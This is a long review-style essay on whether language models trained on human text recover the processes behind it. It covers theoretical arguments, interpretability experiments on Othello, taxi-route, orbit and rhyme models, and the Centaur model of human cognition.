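
The predictor that tracks the state may also be wrong about the mechanism. Someone could produce the same output by tossing a coin and writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails. Each toss provides one bit and an average of one and a half symbols, which again comes to 0.67 bits per symbol. This person simply writes her 1s in pairs, without using states A and B. Good prediction recovers whether a second 1 is still to come, which a predictor needs to know under either mechanism.

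### Sutskever's claim about understanding

The best-known statement of the optimistic view comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, saying that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that a model could use next-token prediction to deduce the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind people's words, and could then guess what an imaginary person with far greater mental ability would do. He said this would work to a decent degree, but not indefinitely.

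The two-state machine supports the first part of this. The predictor with the lowest loss tracks whatever in the source affects the next symbol. Sutskever also says a model has to understand the statistics to compress them, which may be the strongest part of his case. A table of the machine's ten-symbol sequences needs at most 1,024 rows, while a table of ten-word sequences in English, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, would need about 10⁴⁷. No network could store that, so a model that predicts English well must have learned something much more compact, and the facts that produced the text are a good candidate.

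But a compact method that works may differ from the writer's, as the person with the coin differs from the machine. Much also depends on what "well" means. The ten-symbol table comes within 0.01 bits of the best possible score but misses the rule behind the output, and real language models probably use many such partial methods alongside better ones.

The claim about an imaginary genius also assumes that what a model learns from ordinary people applies to a genius. No such person wrote any of the training text, so the loss never measures how well the model predicts what they would write. The model might extrapolate correctly, as someone who can multiply can go on to square fractions, or it might have learned a method that only works for ordinary people.

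The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023 that language models "operate over 'fossilized' outputs of human language" and can't understand because they lack world models. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, quotes both him and Sutskever and leans towards Sutskever, although it concedes that frequent false statements suggest flaws in a model's picture of the world. Marcus is right that the text is a fossil in this sense, but that doesn't rule out learning a world model from it. The output of the two-state machine is also a fossil, and a predictor can still infer the machine's state from it. Experiments on the internal workings of real networks are needed to determine whether they have done anything similar.

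### Text that is harder to predict than to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues against the view that a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. His simplest counterexample is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. One line might read "30031, 59, 509". Whoever wrote the page probably chose 59 and 509 and multiplied them, which is easy, but the model has to predict the factors from the product, which is harder.

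With large primes the difference is enormous. Suppose each prime has 300 digits and the smaller one is always written first. The product determines both factors, so the entropy of the rest of the line is zero, but nobody has published a method that could factor a number of that size in a reasonable time. A model that can't factor the product can only guess among the primes of the right size, and will have a loss of nearly a thousand bits on the first factor. The second factor is then easy for any model that can divide. All of this loss is divergence, which training could in principle remove but in practice almost certainly won't.

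A line that gives a product before its two prime factors is hard to predict because it reverses the order in which the author worked. If the primes came first, a model would only need to multiply. A finished proof can be hard to predict for the same reason.

Yudkowsky also gives less artificial examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which even the scientists may not have been able to predict. GPT-4 has to predict each word of a carefully written text in a limited number of computing steps (he suggests 200), although the author may have spent hours on the text. He also points out that predicting someone's mistakes differs from being prone to them. An actress who knew a person well enough could make the same slips on stage that the person would make, and she might still be the more careful thinker.

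He concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a system trained on such a different task ended up thinking as humans do. He quotes Sutskever approvingly on text as a shadow of the processes that cause it, but he expects a model that predicts text well to work differently from a human. To predict the factors, for example, a model would need a method that the author of the list never used.

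Several readers objected in the essay's comments. One pointed out that the title makes a claim about what GPT models are, while the argument is only about the task they train on. Others questioned what it means to call one task harder than another without saying how well the system has to do each. For instance, nobody could perfectly predict the signals that reach a person's retina, but people predict them well enough to get through the day. The lowest theoretically possible loss is also a poor guide to the loss that a particular network will reach.

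Yudkowsky replied that he was making a narrower claim, that the training task doesn't stop rewarding improvement at the human level. The list of primes proves this, and it refutes the claim that imitation sets a ceiling on ability. But a task can reward a skill that no model trained on it ever acquires. A network trained on trillions of words that included a few pages of large primes would very probably never learn to factor large numbers, and this failure would hardly affect its average loss.

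### Is human behaviour too complex to learn?

The strongest pessimistic claim is that no learner could match human behaviour from examples, let alone recover the process behind it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove this. It imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, trying to build a program that behaves like a person. She can collect as many error-free examples as she has time for, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, existing or future.

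The standard of success is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a human might show in situation s. A program A that chose at random would be right with probability |B_s| / |B|. Dr Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length in bits of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some power of n. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, the program has to be right slightly more than 1% of the time. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, but her chance of success can't be negligible.

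Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any power of n. They start from a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In that problem, a source produces strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to determine which.

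Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it examples from this source, test the resulting program on new ones, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and if it didn't, they almost certainly wouldn't be. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly. But on the standard assumption that problems of this class are hard, his problem has no fast solution, so Dr Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

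Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations. They argue that anyone who finds their AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They extend these conclusions to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy finds a gap between the proof and these conclusions. The proof requires a learning method that works for any source from which a computer can quickly draw examples, but Dr Ingenia needs one that works only for human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images don't look like random dots. A method that worked well on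 people might fail completely on Hirahara's strings, and the proof would then no longer reach a contradiction.

He also argues that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that programs can already learn. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to human beings, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof would then show that no program could feasibly learn to label them, but programs have done so since 2012. It would also apply to deciding whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, which is trivial to learn.

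Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no fast method can learn every source, which computer scientists already accepted in broad terms. To reach their conclusion about AI, they would also have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources. Their generous assumptions about perfect data don't help, because the proof replaces human behaviour with an arbitrary source, which may be much harder to learn.

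Repairing the proof would be difficult. Someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it. They would also have to account for every learning method suiting some kinds of pattern better than others. Networks designed for images learn unusually easily from photographs, and no one has proved that a design couldn't suit human behaviour equally well.

Another possible repair is to look for parts of human behaviour that are hard to learn. People sometimes publish the results of calculations that are practically impossible to reverse, such as Yudkowsky's list of primes. Guerzhoy accepts that a learner would fail on such data, but asks whether the failure would be interesting, since nobody expects a model to guess the key to a secret code. He also notes that people use pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include their written intermediate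 steps, learning may become easier, as later work has proved for some tasks.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a second argument that does not depend on the theorem. Many different procedures can sort a list, and a computer, a brain or a group of people could carry out any of them, so we cannot tell from the sorted list what produced it. This is the same problem as in the example of the squares, and Guerzhoy's criticism does not affect it. He also does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Nobody has shown how much of human text resembles the output of the two-state machine, whose hidden state a simple learner can find, and how much resembles the list of large primes.

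## What do models trained on outputs build inside?

Since 2022, several teams have looked inside networks trained only on outputs, mostly from small artificial worlds such as a board game or a street grid. The researchers know exactly what produced the outputs in these worlds, so they can check whether a network has recovered it.

### Probes and edits

As a network processes a sequence, each layer turns what has come so far into a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to infer a particular fact from these numbers. For example, they could run thousands of sentences through a network, train a probe to tell from the activations whether each sentence is positive or negative, and then test it on new sentences.

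An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network depends on it to make a decision, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image networks that count objects, probes could read the count from certain activations in the last layer, but altering those activations had no effect on the answer. Altering some activations in the middle layers did change the answer, although probes could read little about the count there.

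A probe can also succeed because the fact was easy to work out from the input, so researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. To test whether a network uses the information, they edit the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

### The board behind a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, such as E3. A reader has to know the colour of every disc to tell which moves are legal, but the record doesn't include the colours.

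Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million of these lists, taken from games of random legal moves. They never gave it the rules or a board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because when the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that open on C5, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

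Their probes identified the state of each square (black, white or empty) with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and let the network continue its computation. Over 1,000 test positions, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position when checked against the legal moves on the edited board, down from 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach, which the training data cannot have contained.

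These probes had an extra layer of their own. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, so a disc's label switches every turn even if its colour stays the same. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to tell black from white, which is how people describe the board. A linear probe trained to tell "mine" from "yours" was right 99.6% of the time.

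Much of the board may be easy to guess from the list of moves, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the linear probe with a crude record that notes who first played on each square and ignores every later flip. The probe closed 92% of the gap between this record and a perfect one. The network therefore keeps track of the flips, which are the difficult part.

The network doesn't always rely on the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, it often works out the legal moves before the layer where the complete board appears. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves in these positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and some shortcuts.

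### Tracking a source that stays uncertain

The moves in an Othello game determine the state of the board. In other cases, the output is consistent with several possible states of its source, and the best predictor has to track how likely each one is. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state, but the term doesn't imply that the network believes anything in the ordinary sense.

The two-state machine from the discussion of theory is a simple example. It spends two thirds of its time in state A, so someone who starts watching at a random moment should give A a probability of 2/3. If the first symbol is a 1, the machine is equally likely to have just moved from A to B or from B to A, so the probability of A falls to 1/2. A second 1 takes it back to 2/3. The first 0 shows that the machine is in A, and from then on the probability of A is always 1 or 0. A perfect predictor of this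 machine therefore needs only four belief states.

Shai and colleagues (2024) studied a source with three hidden states in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. When the source's belief states are drawn as points in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state, they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a network to predict the source's next symbol, then looked for a linear map from its activations to the triangle. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal, although the training data contained only symbols.

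Later work supports this result. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) swapped one belief state for another inside a network and found that its predictions changed to match, so the network uses these representations. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found similar patterns in large language models that saw an artificial source's output only in their prompt. All these sources are far simpler than a human author, and researchers had to know the right belief states to look for them. Still, these results are direct evidence against the view that a network trained on outputs can only store which outputs tend to follow which.

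### Stating a rule seen only in examples

Probes find information that a network may be unable to put into words. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024), the study with the unnamed function that Demski cited against Benson-Tilsen, tested whether language models can also describe what they have learned. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's models on distances between known cities and one unnamed city. No single distance reveals the unnamed city's location. Afterwards, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, a model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. In another task, models trained on coin-flip results could report whether the coin was biased.

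The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex rules. Benson-Tilsen's objection applies here too, since the models had already learned about Paris. But they still had to combine many separate facts during training to connect Paris with the unnamed city.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several later experiments with more surprising results. In one, researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it then acted as if it were living in the nineteenth century when asked about other things. Nothing in a list of bird names requires this, but the names would usually come from a nineteenth-century author, and the model seems to have learned something about that likely source as well as the names.

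### A good map and a lost driver

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from networks that predict well but fail when a task changes slightly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) first show that legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the board. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move because columns are rarely full. Yet the program keeps no record of the board.

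Researchers trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". Some networks were trained only on shortest routes and others on random wandering. Nearly every turn they proposed was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. The researchers then tested whether the networks allowed the same subsequent turns after two different routes to the same corner, as they should when the destination is also the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-route network 0.50.

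Small disruptions exposed the problem. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with other legal turns, the share of its routes that stayed on real streets fell from 99% to 69%. The map they drew from the random-route network's journeys included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from real routes with the same rate of random errors was much cleaner.

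This became a standard example of a network with no coherent model of its world. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-route network and found that the map reconstructed from its routes was strange largely because the network kept losing its place on a good internal map.

The researchers could read the taxi's current corner from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to change the taxi's recorded position to another corner, one turn away from the destination. The network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new corner in 93% of test cases, compared with none without the edit and 8% when the researchers inserted a random corner instead. They also found that the network recorded the direction of the destination. When they removed this information,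 the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

The network stores about 4,500 corners as overlapping patterns of activation. When a journey is long and the destination is still far away, which was very rare in training, the signal for the current corner weakens. The pattern for a different corner can then take over, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the correct signal after every move. Success on a harsh detour test rose from 63% to 72%, and the score for treating equivalent routes alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The gains support the explanation, but the network was still far from reliable.

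The networks trained on shortest routes did worse. In one, only 12.7% of corners passed the same 90% test, and the network failed every journey in the harsh detour test. The original conclusion seems right for these networks but too strong for the one trained on random routes.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained on orbits would learn this force law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

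They then gave the network a little further training to predict the force on each planet. If it had already been using something like Newton's law, this should have been easy. Instead its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find a law that fitted them. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found

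F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

The search found a different, equally absurd law for each of four other samples. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. A light planet's mass, m₁, has almost no effect on its path around a heavy sun, so a list of positions contains very little information about it. Training on prediction can't reward a network for learning this sort of fact about a source. But the planet's small mass doesn't explain why all five laws also left out the distance or got its effect wrong, since distance strongly affects the path.

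Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the first team represented positions. That team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Even after 20 billion tokens, it had learned this ordering only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

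What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all you need to apply Newton's law.

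The networks that were given more of the past also predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two points. Training a network to predict orbits should therefore favor Kepler's method. Newton's method would be more useful for a problem outside the training data, such as the path of a rocket, but that would not improve the network's predictions of orbits during training. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not edit the activations, so the evidence that their networks use the forces and ellipses is weaker than the evidence that the Othello network uses its board.

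### The same picture with tangled insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs look identical. Each tiny network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces a single picture that shows everything the network can do.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor picked favourites from 15 pictures, and the program made altered copies of the networks that generated them. Nobody set a target, but over many generations this process led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network, with the same layout but new weights, to reproduce the skull by the usual method of making small corrections to reduce the error. This is unusually similar to training on finished text, because the second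 network learned only from the finished picture and not from the breeding that led to it.

In the Picbreeder network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate parts correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork in which symmetry appears only at the final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network might open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network "fractured", because it handles one idea in several unconnected places, and "entangled", because ideas that should be separate interfere with each other.

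They think this limits creativity because making something new usually means changing one regularity and keeping the rest. Someone who draws a butterfly with one small wing will probably shrink the pattern on that wing too. A network that has stored the two wings separately has no easy way to do this. They expect the problem to be worst "in the borderlands of human knowledge", where there are few examples and a network has to extend a general principle.

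Kumar and colleagues have much weaker evidence that language models have this problem. They report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 instead of 9 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and they accept that such failures become harder to find as models grow. They argue that the tangle could remain even when the mistakes disappear. This is true of the skull but difficult to test in a model with billions of weights.

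The analogy also has a weakness that they only partly address. The trained network had one picture to copy, and nothing pushed it to represent that picture compactly. A language model has to cover trillions of words with far fewer weights, which pushes it to reuse what it learns. People also get new work from a language model by changing the prompt, not by turning one of its weights up or down. The weight changes are more relevant to later learning, which works by changing weights. A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), found that the well-organised Picbreeder networks forget less when they learn something new.

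Picbreeder's visitors also favoured networks that varied in sensible ways, because they chose pictures whose altered copies looked interesting. The skull network's orderly internal structure came from that history of selection, which the finished image does not show, and copying the image did not recover the structure.

### How a language model adds and rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chatbots. They approximated parts of the network with a simpler model made of features that people can interpret, traced how these features influenced each other, and tested the results by strengthening or suppressing features in the original network. The method captures only part of what the model computes.

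The model computed 36 + 59 along two routes at once. One estimated the approximate total. The other worked out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

So the model had learned to describe the schoolbook method from its training text without adopting it. It had to answer at once, with nowhere to write down a carried digit, and learned a method suited to that. Such methods can be fragile. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that several models add from left to right and look only one digit ahead to guess whether there will be a carry. That isn't enough to determine the first digit of 147 + 255, because the middle digits add up to 9 and whether they carry depends on the last digits,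 two places ahead.

The study of rhyme found that the model selected a rhyming word first and then chose earlier words to fit it, which is closer to what a writer does. The researchers gave the model a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

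When a poet picks a couplet's rhyme first, the earlier words depend on it, so a model that predicts the rhyme early will predict those words better. A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the study, gave a smaller example. To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model has to at least partly predict the word that follows, such as "astronomer". Next-token prediction therefore rewards some planning even though the plan doesn't appear in the text.

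It is unclear how much of Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme planning came from learning to predict text, because the model had also been through post-training, some of which may have rewarded good verse. Later studies suggest that not all models plan rhymes. *What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of a planned rhyme at the line break in Google's Gemma2 9B but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Qwen-3 14B began the second line with little planning, and features that signal the approaching end of a line became active about halfway through. All these models can produce rhymes, so a rhyming couplet alone doesn't show whether a model planned it.

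Choosing a rhyme in advance is also a small part of writing a poem. The experiments show a model selecting a target and working towards it within one line, but not drafting a line, judging it weak and starting again, as the writers Hayes and Flower studied did constantly.

### When outputs reveal their source

Whether a network recovers the source seems to depend heavily on how varied the outputs are. Li and colleagues also trained an Othello network on about 110,000 championship games. Vafa and colleagues later tested whether this network and the one trained on random games treated equivalent positions alike. The random-game network scored 0.98 and the championship network scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves with other legal ones, the championship network completed only about two thirds of its games legally, while the random-game network was barely affected.

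Experts play only a small fraction of the possible moves, so their games contain few examples of what happens after a strange one. Similarly, shortest routes never include a recovery from a wrong turn. The amount of data could also explain the Othello result, since there were almost 200 times as many random games as expert ones. That explanation is less convincing for the taxis. Vafa and colleagues trained a third network on routes that were nearly the shortest, with 14 times as much data as for the shortest routes. It scored no better at recognising equivalent routes than the network trained on the shortest routes, whereas the one trained on random wandering did score better.

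This result raises a concern about training on finished text, because a polished proof or novel resembles a championship game or a shortest route. Its author has removed the failed attempts. People do post some of their failed attempts, and these may help models partly as random moves did in Othello, but nobody has measured how much.

Varied training data may not lead a network to learn the underlying process if a substitute predicts just as well. For the orbit networks given a long history, training provided little pressure to use forces rather than ellipses. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the Othello board, the boards were often wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. A network can confuse two situations without predicting any worse, as long as the same things can happen next in both. Changing the training task may reduce such confusions. Among the smaller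 taxi networks that Beckmann and colleagues compared, the one that recorded the streets most accurately was also trained to predict its own next internal state, a method introduced in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025).

For human text, these experiments suggest that a model will more easily recover what a passage is about, or how a line will end, than the steps the author took in writing it. The position of a disc affects which moves are possible for the rest of the game, and a chosen rhyme affects the words leading up to it. An idea that a writer briefly considered and dropped may have no effect on the text, in which case learning to have such ideas wouldn't help a model predict it.

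## Do models that reproduce human answers reach them as people do?

Researchers can edit a network's activations and see what changes, but they can't do this to a person, so to compare the two they need other evidence of how each reached an answer. When adding 36 and 59, someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry gets 85, while someone who estimates is more likely to be off by one or two, so their mistakes differ even if they are right equally often. Column addition also takes longer when the numbers have more digits, and it produces the 5 in 95 before the 9. Someone adding in columns may mutter "carry the one." A brain scan might even show whether brain activity is more alike for sums that need a carry or for sums with similar totals.

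Any of these signs can distinguish two systems that are weakly equivalent, meaning that they give the same answers. A clear difference in the signs is good evidence that the systems use different steps, while a match is weaker evidence that they use the same ones, because different steps might leave the same signs.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model meant to reproduce human behaviour, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. In one experiment, participants learned which trees grow best in two gardens, and the text records each tree, the key the person pressed and the points they won.

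To build Centaur, the researchers then added a small set of weights to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 0.15% as many as the model already had, and trained only those. They computed the loss only on the words that recorded a person's choice. The data contain people's choices but almost nothing about how they made them, so Centaur is a direct test of what a model can learn about people from their outputs.

Binz and colleagues compared its predictions with those of the original Llama and of specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. The average losses were:

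| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64% (geometric mean), compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment. However, each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from the earlier choices in the prompt. The three-option game was also a weaker test of generalisation than it sounds, because the training data included similar games with two options and with more than three.

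Centaur also reproduced some human weaknesses. In a study of economic games, people had found it easier to predict other people's moves than those of an artificial player with matched statistics. Centaur predicted the people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial player's 35% of the time. A shared weakness is usually better evidence of a shared process than a shared success is, because different processes can produce the same success. This one is weaker evidence than usual, because Centaur was trained to predict people's mistakes as well as their good choices.

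The evidence from timing is indirect. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when there is more uncertainty about which response to make. Binz and colleagues measured how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options and used this to predict nearly four million human response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 75% using Llama's probabilities and 77% using the specialised models'. These percentages include stable differences in the data, such as some people being slow throughout, so Centaur's probabilities explain only part of the 87%. Centaur can indicate which choices will slow people down, but it does about the same amount of computation for a hard choice as for an easy one.

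### Where Centaur stops behaving like a person

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave Centaur a memory test that involves repeating a list of digits. People can commonly repeat about seven, but Bowers (2025) reported that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 perfectly. A network of this type has access to every earlier word in its prompt, so nothing in its design imposes a human memory limit, and training on people's answers had not created one.

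An experiment with long lists is a better test of mechanism than another with lists of ordinary length. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) argues that agreement with data supports a claim only if the test could have shown the claim to be false. A system with a human memory and one with a much larger memory can give the same answers on short lists, but not on long ones.

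Bowers also found that Centaur could still answer accurately when asked to respond within one millisecond. This is less convincing as a test of speed, since Centaur cannot work faster on request. But a good simulation of a hurried person should have made more mistakes.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions it receives. They chose the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and altered the prompts in three ways. One version left out the instructions. Another replaced them with an order to choose J every time, regardless of the rest of the text. The third removed everything except the person's sequence of choices.

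Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or the false ones. It beat them on two tasks when given only the sequence of choices. It did best with the original prompts, so it made some use of the information that the altered prompts left out. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

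The results from the bare sequences support part of this conclusion, because they show that a model can score well on some tasks without knowing what the person was choosing between. The false instructions are a weaker test because the prompt still contained the choices of someone who had never received those instructions. An observer who understood the order to press J, and then saw the person press I several times, would sensibly predict that the person would keep ignoring the order. Removing the instructions is also a weaker test, because the remaining text often gave the points for each choice, and a reader could use them to work out the aim of the game.

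Another dispute concerns a task that psychologists designed to distinguish two ways of learning. The player picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet, but on 30% of trips it goes to the other one. The player then makes a second choice on the planet, which may yield treasure. Suppose a spaceship makes a rare trip to the other planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will take the same ship again, while one who plans will switch ships, because the other ship usually flies to that planet.

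Some people mostly repeat, some mostly plan, and others do a mixture. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, its runs covered the same range. But the task was built to distinguish between two human strategies, and a system that uses neither might still produce the signs of both.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur reproduces human answers without reaching them as people do. They list the mechanisms that psychologists think people use in the task, including updating an option's value after each reward, holding a few items in a limited memory, and combining the odds of each flight with the value of each planet. Of the mechanisms on their list, they credit Centaur only with the ability to retain earlier events. They also report that five other language models, given information about the task's rewards but not trained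 on human choices, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. The comparison is rough because they had to estimate these models' probabilities by sampling repeated answers.

They judge Centaur's mechanisms largely from its design. For example, they say it doesn't learn from each reward because its weights stay fixed during the game. But a network with fixed weights can still update a running estimate in its activations, as the experiments on belief states showed. To find out whether Centaur does this, researchers would have to probe and edit its activations, as they have with networks trained on Othello.

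Binz and colleagues had not responded to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026). In their published article, they anticipate the objection that prediction isn't explanation, and they leave turning the model into a theory to future research. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early draft of that article presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version tempered this claim.

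It also shows how Centaur could help researchers without working as people do. In one experiment, people chose between two products using four expert ratings of each. DeepSeek-R1, given the transcripts, suggested that people counted the positive ratings and used the best expert to break ties. A simple model of this strategy scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the simple model had missed, and found that people had sided with a better expert against the majority. They replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules, and the simple model's score fell to 71.7.

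Centaur showed how much of people's behaviour was predictable here, and the simple model provided the explanation. Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulated participant to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. AlphaFold is useful to biologists even though predicting a protein's final shape doesn't reveal how it folded. Centaur could be useful in the same way, but its digit span suggests that psychologists should test its predictions on people before relying on them far outside its training data.

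### Staying with an idea or moving on

The order in which someone thinks of ideas can reveal something about their creative search that the ideas alone do not. Suppose two people think of the same uses for a brick. One lists a doorstop, a paperweight and a bookend, then building a wall or an oven. The other alternates between using bricks to hold things in place and using them to build. The two lists would score the same on the number of ideas or their originality.

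Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024), in *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared how people and models move from one answer to the next. They used the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, and a simpler task of naming members of a category. A program sorted the answers into categories and measured how similar in meaning each answer was to the previous one. The researchers counted a jump when an answer was in a new category and its meaning was different enough from that of the previous answer.

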